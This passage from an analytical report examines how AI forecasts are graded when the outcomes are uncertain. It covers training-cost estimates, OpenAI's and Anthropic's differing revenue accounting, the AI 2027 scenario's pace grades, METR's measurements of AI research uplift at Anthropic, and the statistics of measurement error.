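By these shares, total spending on R&D computing is 4 to 10 times the spending on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a factor of 1.2 to 4 for the models they studied. The two ranges measure slightly different things, because a company's total includes basic research and models it never releases. Still, the newer evidence suggests $90 million was too low for GPT-4's development. If its final run was also about a tenth of the total, the hardware cost was closer to $400 million. By the same shares, the R&D computing behind DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million, well below the largest outside estimates.

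The shares for final runs are rough estimates. For MiniMax, the video generator Hailuo 02 makes up about 40% of the estimated cost of final runs, and the estimate for Hailuo 02 itself ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%. OpenAI's total comes from leaked documents with projections for the end of 2024, which listed $1 billion of research computing spread over "multiple years". Epoch took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion. If the period was three years, the total is $6 billion and the share for final runs falls to 8%.

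Even a published account can be wrong. Denain and Wu say MiniMax spent the $141 million over four quarters, from late 2024 to September 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis of the same company's documents gives $142 million for only the last three of those quarters. Unless the two figures count different things, one of the periods must be wrong. If the $141 million covers nine months, a full year at that rate would come to $188 million, and the share spent on final runs would be 17% instead of 22.6%.

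Anthropic filed its prospectus for a sale of shares in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter. These figures are much more reliable than the press reports Epoch had used for 2025, when Anthropic apparently spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

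Such totals don't reveal what one model cost. Applying Denain and Wu's shares to the $4.1 billion gives $390 million to $930 million for all of Anthropic's final runs in 2025. That range is narrower than the one for GPT-4.5, but it relies on shares from other companies and covers several models. Disclosure has narrowed estimates of companies' total spending and of the cost of DeepSeek's final runs, for which the chip-hours are public and the hourly price is the main uncertainty. It has narrowed estimates for single models from OpenAI and Anthropic much less.

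Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would reach an amortized cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which is a month away. Checking the projection requires the chip-hours of the largest training run and the price and age of its chips. A company's total spending on computing doesn't provide any of these figures.

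## OpenAI's revenue: a total that depends on the accounting

Reports of an AI developer's revenue can differ widely, even though revenue should be easier to establish than the cost of a model. Developers rarely disclose what they spent on one model, but they add up what customers pay them and tell their investors the total. In autumn 2026, news organisations reported OpenAI's revenue for the same month first as nearly $70 billion a year and then as almost $50 billion. AI 2027 had predicted $55 billion for the leading company, which falls between the two figures.

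### Annualized revenue

Both figures are annualized revenue, also called a run rate. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as an informal measurement that extends the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage.

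More is known about Anthropic's method. In May, Willison quoted a Reuters column that gave the formula on the word of an anonymous source:

annualized revenue = 13 × usage fees of the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees.

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus later gave the same formula.

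The prospectus also gives revenue under US accounting rules, which can be used to check the run rate. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion annualized. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* reports a run rate above $65 billion at the end of July, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September. The annualized revenue falls between the two, as the quarter's average should.

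When a company grows this fast, the date of a run-rate figure matters more than the formula behind it. By October 31 Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion, up 14% in one month. The prospectus warns that nobody outside the company has verified this number, that holidays can affect it, and that it may include payments from customers later found to have broken the usage rules.

### Sales through partners

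Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their services through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100 through one of these cloud companies, which keeps $20. The AI developer can record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or just $80 of revenue, and its profit is the same either way.

Accountants call the first method gross reporting and the second net reporting. The choice depends on whether the developer is the "principal" in the sale, which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or an "agent" that helps someone else sell it. Anthropic considers itself the principal and reports the full amount. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) quotes accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.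 Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

The choice makes little difference for Anthropic. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by 6 to 10%. Long's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relays Reuters' analysis of a confidential version of the prospectus, which put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at almost $4.6 billion. About 47% came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Subtracting these fees would reduce total revenue by 7.6%, which is within the range the source gave Axios.

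Gross reporting also makes Anthropic's growth look slightly faster, because the share of its sales made through the two clouds rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If the fee was always 16%, the difference between gross and net revenue grew from about 2% of gross revenue in 2023 to 7.5% in 2025. This effect is negligible compared with the roughly twelvefold growth in Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

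### From $70 billion to $50 billion

At the start of September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualized revenue. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the figure was nearing $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* put the end-of-September figure at close to $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* says the *Financial Times* had seen documents shared with OpenAI's backers.

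The $20 billion drop in OpenAI's reported revenue came from a difference in accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the higher figure came from information shared with investors, who wanted a number comparable to Anthropic's. Somebody had therefore "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue by counting partner sales in full. A time series built from the headlines would show revenue rising by up to 75% in September and falling by almost 30% in October, though neither change happened.

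The lower figure has better support. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* reports that a source gave Reuters the same number. *“钱”途未卜？* (Zhuo and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly in November that annualized revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter. These accounts probably all rely on the company's own books, so they confirm the figure OpenAI calculated but don't establish that its accounting was correct.

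Nobody has published the calculation behind the $70 billion. Counting partner sales in full added $20 billion, or 40%, to OpenAI's revenue, a surprisingly large increase given that the same change adds 6 to 10% to Anthropic's. Even if all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have had to keep 29% of it, well above the 16% that Amazon and Google kept from Anthropic's sales. If half had come through partners, they would have had to keep 57% of those sales. OpenAI's terms with Microsoft may be that different from Anthropic's terms with its partners, or the adjustment may have included something else.

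The day after the *Financial Times* article, Bloomberg reported a third figure, a run rate of $70 billion that OpenAI expected to reach by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). This was a forecast for December, while the earlier figure was an estimate for September. Growth then stalled, and OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of around $62 billion.

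### Grading the forecast of $55 billion

AI 2027's forecast of $55 billion is 10% above the latest figure by OpenAI's own accounting, $50 billion, and 21% below the grossed-up figure of $70 billion. The disagreement is modest when expressed in time. AI 2027 had $18 billion for 2025, so it expected revenue to triple in a year. At that rate, revenue would grow from $50 billion to $55 billion in one month and to $70 billion in between three and four months.

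OpenAI's own accounting is the better basis for measuring growth because it matches the starting figure. The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 prediction against about $20 billion for OpenAI, which presumably counts only OpenAI's share of partner sales. By that method, OpenAI's revenue has since grown by a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.1 in AI 2027. Dividing $70 billion by $20 billion gives a factor of 3.5, which would make the forecast look too cautious, but part of that increase comes from the change of method. If partner sales made up the same proportion of revenue in both years, counting them in full both times would give a factor of 2.5 again.

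But AI 2027 made its forecast for the leading company, not for OpenAI. The table compares the two candidates at the end of September.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Partner sales in full | about $71 billion | nearly $70 billion |
| Only the company's share | $64 billion to $67 billion | almost $50 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic are practically tied when both count partner sales in full, and a small error in either figure could change the order. If both count only their own share of those sales, Anthropic leads by at least $14 billion. Comparing OpenAI's grossed-up figure with Anthropic's net revenue would wrongly put OpenAI ahead. Comparing the published figures exaggerates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic's figure is gross and OpenAI's is net.

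In October, Anthropic's revenue rose to $81 billion, or $73 billion to $76 billion after subtracting its partners' fees, while OpenAI's stayed roughly flat, which left Anthropic ahead by either accounting method. If the leading company is the one with the most revenue, AI 2027's forecast was too low whichever method is used. Anthropic had already passed $55 billion by the end of July, since even a 10% reduction of its $65 billion leaves $58.5 billion. A grader who keeps following OpenAI, as the AI Futures Project did for 2025, will find the forecast slightly too high unless OpenAI's revenue rises by 10% in December. The choice of company therefore matters more than the choice of accounting method. The scenario can't be used to decide between the companies, because its leading company is fictional and leads in AI research as well as in revenue.

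### The survey's largest surprise

The AI Digest survey asked respondents to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which avoided having to name a leader. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI called this underestimate the most striking result of the survey, since the respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

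One possible explanation is that they misread the question and forecast the revenue of the whole year. For a company that grows quickly, this is far less than annualized revenue at the end of the year. If revenue rises at a steady percentage rate from an annualized *R*₀ to an annualized *R*₁ over one year, the total for that year is

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / ln(*R*₁/*R*₀).

Epoch AI estimates that the companies' annualized revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If it grew from there to $30.4 billion over 2025, total revenue for the year would be $15.4 billion, very close to the median forecast. A forecaster who predicted revenue perfectly but misread the question as asking for the year's total would therefore have given almost the same number as the median respondent.

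The respondents' explanations suggest that few of them made this mistake. Of the 33 explanations given, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to revenue for the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, pointed out that the survey supplied annualized figures as background. Anyone who multiplied those figures by an expected growth rate would have got an annualized forecast, whether or not they understood the term.

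The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, an outdated figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With hindsight, annualized revenue at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion, with around $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the new one. That $5.1 billion difference is about a third of the $14.4 billion by which the median forecast missed.

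On a logarithmic scale, the survey's outdated starting value accounts for more of the forecast error. The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast. The true starting value was 1.36 times the survey's figure, and actual growth from the true value (4.75-fold) was 1.4 times the growth the median forecast implied from the survey's figure (3.4-fold). These two factors multiply to 1.9, so by this calculation the outdated starting value and the underestimated growth contributed about equally. Epoch AI put more weight on growth, because even tripling the correct starting value would have left the forecast more than $11 billion short.

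It is hard to tell which account is right without knowing what the respondents assumed. Many wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, which is less than the 3.4-fold growth implied by their median forecast. Some may have noticed that the background figure was out of date and adjusted for it. Someone who knew the correct value of $6.4 billion and expected 2.5-fold growth would also have forecast $16 billion, without being influenced by the outdated figure.

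### Why the miss survives

The stale figure may excuse the forecasters, but their median forecast of $16 billion for the three companies' combined revenue was still about half the observed value. No plausible accounting change is large enough to explain that gap. OpenAI alone had about $20 billion in revenue, more than the median forecast for all three.

That leaves about $10 billion for Anthropic and xAI. Counting only Anthropic's share of partner sales would lower the total by at most about $1 billion, to $29.4 billion. The most important uncertainty is whether to count OpenAI's partner sales in full. Doing so would make the forecast's miss larger, raising the total to about $38 billion if the adjustment was 40% as in September 2026. Depending on the accounting, the outcome is between 1.8 and 2.4 times the forecast.

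Anthropic's prospectus also allows a rough check on the 2025 outcome. The company started the year at an annualized $0.9 billion. To take in $4.6 billion over the year, it needed to end at an annualized rate of about $8 billion if revenue rose by the same number of dollars each month, or about $13 billion if it rose by the same percentage. The $10 billion left for Anthropic and xAI is compatible with that range, although the test would be tighter if xAI's part were known separately.

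Few of the other outcomes allow this kind of check. Epoch AI's imputed values for training compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own test, and the top of its range for the cost of GPT-4.5 is nine times the bottom. The two figures for OpenAI's revenue differ by a factor of 1.4, and most of that difference apparently comes from a known choice of accounting method. An analyst who knew the partners' share could convert one figure into the other. Invoices, bank accounts and, once a company goes public, regular financial reports also record revenue.

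OpenAI is still privately held and plans to go public in 2027, so for now its revenue figures come from leaks and executives' remarks. A prospectus would probably show how much it sells through partners and how much of the revenue those partners keep. It could also change the 2026 revenue figure after people have already used that figure to grade their forecasts.

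## AI 2027: grading a scenario against uncertain outcomes

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025 from its scenario AI 2027. It concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed. This figure combines results for compute, benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue and uplift, so a measurement error in any of them can change it.

### From 15 predictions to one number

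The group gave each prediction a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress was on schedule, 2 that it was twice as fast as predicted and 0.5 that it was half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is

pace = observed change / predicted change.

On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best score had risen by 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13, a pace of 0.19.

The group then sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the kind of average. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. These are higher because seven of the predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. Compute has 47% of the weight in a direct average, but would have only 20% in an average over five categories.

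The group prefers categories because most of its uncertainty is about how capable a model will be for a given amount of compute, and other predictions track capability more directly. That is a good reason to give compute less weight, but it doesn't determine how much less. The weight affects the pace, which the group uses to shift the scenario's dates.

The scenario starts in April 2025. Its takeoff, the period between full coding automation and superintelligence, begins 21 months later, in January 2027, and lasts all year. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the same progress would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, so takeoff would begin in December 2027. The table shows the same calculation for the other averages.

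| Pace | Kind of average | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the start of takeoff by eleven months. These dates also assume that the pace stays constant. The group expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this it put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

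### The largest training run of 2025

In *AI 2027*, the leading company has by late 2025 released a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and is building data centres that could train a model with a thousand times GPT-4's compute. The AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had in fact trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. If so, the largest training run hardly grew in the scenario's first months, and the pace for this prediction is close to zero.

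The guess is hard to check because GPT-4.5's compute is so uncertain. Estimates range from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores, to 5.6 × 10²⁶, based on hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶. That is almost eight times the low estimate for GPT-4.5, which would make the guess wrong, but slightly less than the high estimate, which would make it right.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's compute at around 10²⁷ FLOP. The figure is speculative, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power, because the analyst found no reliable estimates for recent models. If it is correct, a model of the predicted size appeared in April 2026, a few months late, and a pace near zero makes the forecast look much worse than it was.

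### Two forecast curves for time horizons

The group had a different problem with time horizons, because the graph it shared in April 2025 showed its own forecast incorrectly. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but the same observed values grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the same forecasting model.

Anyone who relied on the graph in April 2025 expected faster growth than actually occurred, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast. The 1.04 figure is a better test of the model behind the graph, though it also depends on which of the model's many possible trajectories is used. The group used a central one among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It added that its newer model would have given a pace between the two figures had it existed in April 2025.

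### Measuring uplift

Uplift, the speedup in research from AI assistance, is the worst-measured outcome in the scenario. In AI 2027, AI assistance makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Measuring this directly would require knowing how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. AI companies don't withhold AI from half their staff to measure the difference, so graders rely on experiments with other programmers, surveys, and indirect signs such as the amount of code.

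In the best-known experiment, which METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They were 19% slower with AI, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the trial. If each task took 19% longer, the uplift was 1/1.19, or 0.84. The developers thought AI had made them faster.

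METR then began a follow-up trial with newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these tools do speed developers up, but the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to work without it. Many also ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on one task didn't show how much they got done.

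Holding back tasks can lower the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the rest. With AI the ten tasks take 7.5 hours instead of 10, an uplift of 1.33. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR will measure an uplift of 1.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) cite METR's result as an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value because of this selection. His own median estimate for coding was 2.

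People who estimate their own uplift usually give higher numbers. Early in 2026, the median answer among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. By April, the geometric mean in an Anthropic survey was 4. METR (2026) asked survey respondents separately about speed and about the value of the work done. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for value were 1.4 to 2. A programmer who uses AI to produce three times as many charts, some of them of little value, could truthfully give both answers.

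METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Another reason for caution is that developers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI helped them.

Even an accurate answer of "4" could mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without any AI, including in meetings and when thinking. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had that effect. If "4" refers only to coding speed, a programmer who used to spend half the day on other work would finish that day's work in 62.5% of the time, an overall uplift of 1.6.

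Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the eightfold increase implies an uplift above 2 for researchers' work as a whole, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

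### How a lower starting value changed the grade

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 before METR's trial. After the trial, it lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about as high as its original estimate for the start of the year, so there seemed to have been very little progress. The resulting pace was only 17%.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the forecast has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 during the year, and the group later estimates that it rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the old starting value of 1.2, the increase is 0.05 out of a predicted 0.3, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the revised value of 1.0, the increase is 0.25, or 83%.

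Uplift was well short of the predicted level, but it may have grown almost as fast as predicted. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote that this made the low grade "arguably" too harsh. But a late start affects when uplift will reach a given level as much as slow growth does, so the group can't simply replace 17% with 83%.

A rough reconstruction of the headline figure shows how much the doubtful inputs affect it. The reconstruction weights five categories equally: SWE-bench Verified at 19%, time horizons at 104%, revenue and company valuations at 80%, uplift at 17%, and compute at 100%, where "mostly on pace" is treated as 100%. The average is 64%, close to the published figure, though the group's exact categories may differ.

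| Change to the reconstruction | Average pace |
|---|---|
| No change | 64% |
| Largest training run at zero, the six other compute predictions on schedule | 61% |
| Time horizons compared with the incorrectly drawn curve | 56% |
| Both of these changes | 54% |
| Uplift at 83%, other values unchanged | 77% |

Although the training run is very uncertain, it matters least here because it is one of seven predictions in one of five categories. Uplift matters most because it is the only prediction in its category. Going from 54% to 77% moves the start of takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2027.

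### The grade of August 2026

In August, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and found that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. They used 75% for their forecasts. They removed predictions whose dates were long past, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025. They also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company because they had too little data. They now estimated uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally.

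Part of the increase from 65% to 75% may therefore come from the change in what they counted. In the reconstruction above, removing SWE-bench Verified raises the average from 64% to 75% without any new progress. Dropping an old benchmark makes sense for describing the current situation, but the two grades then don't show how much AI sped up between February and August. To measure that, the group would have to apply the August rules to the February data.

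Removing the late-2025 compute figures also makes the grade easier to calculate, because nobody has to decide how large the biggest training run of 2025 was. The size of that run is still uncertain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on uplift so far appeared on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for its data analysis.

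METR measured how quickly the models improved instead of asking how much faster people worked. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought the true figure was probably around 2, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

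The result depends partly on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including newer internal models, which outsiders can't test, raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

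METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing material in general terms, so the redactions don't suggest that it hid a contrary result. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders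 can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

A disagreement over Anthropic's August report shows how much a redaction can matter. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

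Others have explained the published scores without giving AI most of the credit. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same technique later than OpenAI. This would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks when the comparison includes other developers' models.

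dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted well. A jump from a larger model would not repeat itself every year, whereas a higher growth rate might continue. METR had considered and rejected the idea that there was only a jump. With so few models, the public scores leave room for a mixture of the two.

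### Comparing the assessment with AI 2027

METR's figure and AI 2027's prediction are both 1.9, but they refer to different quantities. METR's figure is the acceleration of overall progress from all causes. AI 2027's prediction covers only the speed-up in AI software research that comes from AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how to get from one to the other. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the software part, that part has to accelerate by more than the total. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Let *A* be the acceleration of overall progress due to AI, and *k* the ratio of compute's former contribution to software's. The required speed-up in software research is then

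*S* = 1 + (*A* − 1)(1 + *k*).

Cotra's range corresponds to a *k* between 0.5 and 1. The table applies the formula to several of METR's results, attributing 80% of each acceleration to AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Overall acceleration | Part due to AI (*A*) | Software speed-up (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
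| Before the newest internal models | 1.7 | 1.56 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.52 | 3.3 to 4.0 |

Reality had already passed AI 2027's level for the end of 2026 according to METR's main estimate, but was still behind it according to the estimate that includes all developers. It was far behind if nostalgebraist is right that AI caused little of the acceleration.

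Researchers' own productivity must have risen by even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software research grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up software research by a factor of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

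The agreement between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold acceleration would require 3.7 times as much labour instead of 6.3. A grader given an uplift of "2" or "10" therefore has to check what the number measures, because both can be correct for the same company on the same day.

### Using the grade to move forecast dates

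On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's results implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, or "uplift". This put reality five months ahead of AI 2027, whereas in February uplift had been far behind schedule. Uplift did rise during those nine months, but the method of measuring it also changed, from surveys and a trial with open-source developers to the benchmark scores of one company's models, including unreleased ones.

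All the forecasters in the group now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They used the term for AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group named METR's assessment as the most important reason for the change.

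There are good reasons to let such comparisons change a forecast. The AI Futures Project says its method is to write down a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are following it, and then stretch or compress the rest. A forecaster who commits to numbers in advance can't easily reinterpret every new event as confirmation. The method also provides evidence earlier than a forecast of one distant date would, since 15 predictions for 2025 can fail long before anyone knows what happens in 2027.

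Until November the group used the overall grade cautiously. In August, a pace of 75% implied that AI able to replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and 60% implied early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier by only one month because of this comparison. He thought it notable that extrapolations of time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But those three quantities also go into the grade, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

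Measurements themselves had a larger effect. In April, two months after publishing a grade of 65%, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their reasons included METR's revised time horizons, results for new models and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

One objection to moving dates is that the early predictions in AI 2027 are not very distinctive. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary, if important, technology could also have predicted larger data centres, better benchmark scores and $18 billion in revenue for 2025. The success of those predictions is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will then automate research and improve itself rapidly. Only uplift bears directly on that step, and its data are the least reliable.

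Averaging can also hide a serious error in one input. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post quoted an analysis of Cotra's earlier forecasting model. The model came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing they would get per dollar, but it assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, while the analysis puts the figure at 200%. Grading the three inputs separately and averaging the results would have made the model look fairly good, even though the error in the rate of algorithmic improvement was large enough to spoil its forecast.

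The November update relies mainly on uplift, which avoids the problem of averaging but makes the update more vulnerable to an error in METR's estimate. Before the assessment, the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. A result that surprising can mean the model was wrong, the measurement was too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues mostly looked for faults in their model. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged that their calculations might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

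Their dates also vary with the method. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched 1.7 in November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because this ruled out many of the fastest runs. Extrapolating staff members' estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. METR's figure remains uncertain under all of these methods. METR said a value as low as 1.3 would not surprise it, and at that value AI's 80% share would be an acceleration of only 1.24.

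## What errors in the outcomes do to a test, and how to correct for them

METR's figure for Anthropic is uncertain enough to reverse the verdict on a single forecast. The effects of such errors are more predictable over many forecasts. Economists and weather forecasters, who also grade predictions against estimates, have worked out much of the theory.

### Random errors make every forecaster look worse

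Let *x* again be the true value, *e* the measurement error, *y* = *x* + *e* the observed value and *f* the forecast. A common way to grade is to square each miss and average the squares. If E stands for the average over very many forecasts, then

E(*y* − *f*)² = E(*x* − *f*)² + E(*e*²) + 2E[(*x* − *f*)*e*].

The first term on the right is the forecaster's real squared error. If the measurement errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true values or the forecasts, the last term is zero and E(*e*²) is the variance of the errors, *σ*². That leaves

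E(*y* − *f*)² = E(*x* − *f*)² + *σ*².

The added *σ*² is the same for all forecasters, so everyone looks worse but the order stays the same.

Estimates of training compute show how large this effect can be. Epoch AI grades them Confident, Likely or Speculative, which correspond to 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 either way. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution on the logarithmic scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviations are 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91 orders of magnitude.

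Suppose forecaster A's typical (root mean square) miss is 0.2 orders of magnitude and forecaster B's is 0.3. Measured against outcomes of the Likely grade, their misses appear to be 0.64 and 0.68. A is still ahead, but B's typical miss appears only 6% larger than A's, when it is actually 50% larger.

Chance can easily reverse such a narrow lead in a small sample. If the two forecasters' misses are normally distributed and independent of each other, A's lead reaches two standard errors after about 31 outcomes with perfect data and after about 340 with Likely data. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries.

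The ranking of forecasters can change if the errors in the outcomes don't average zero. Suppose one forecaster's benchmark predictions are always 5 points too high and another's are always 5 points too low, so the two are equally accurate. If weak elicitation lowers every measured score by 5 points, the first forecaster appears to miss by 10 points and the second by none, however many benchmarks they predict.

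### When the forecast and the outcome share a source

An error that averages zero can still distort the ranking if the same error went into a forecast. As long as the errors are unrelated to the true values, the general formula becomes

E(*y* − *f*)² = E(*x* − *f*)² + *σ*² − 2 Cov(*f*, *e*).

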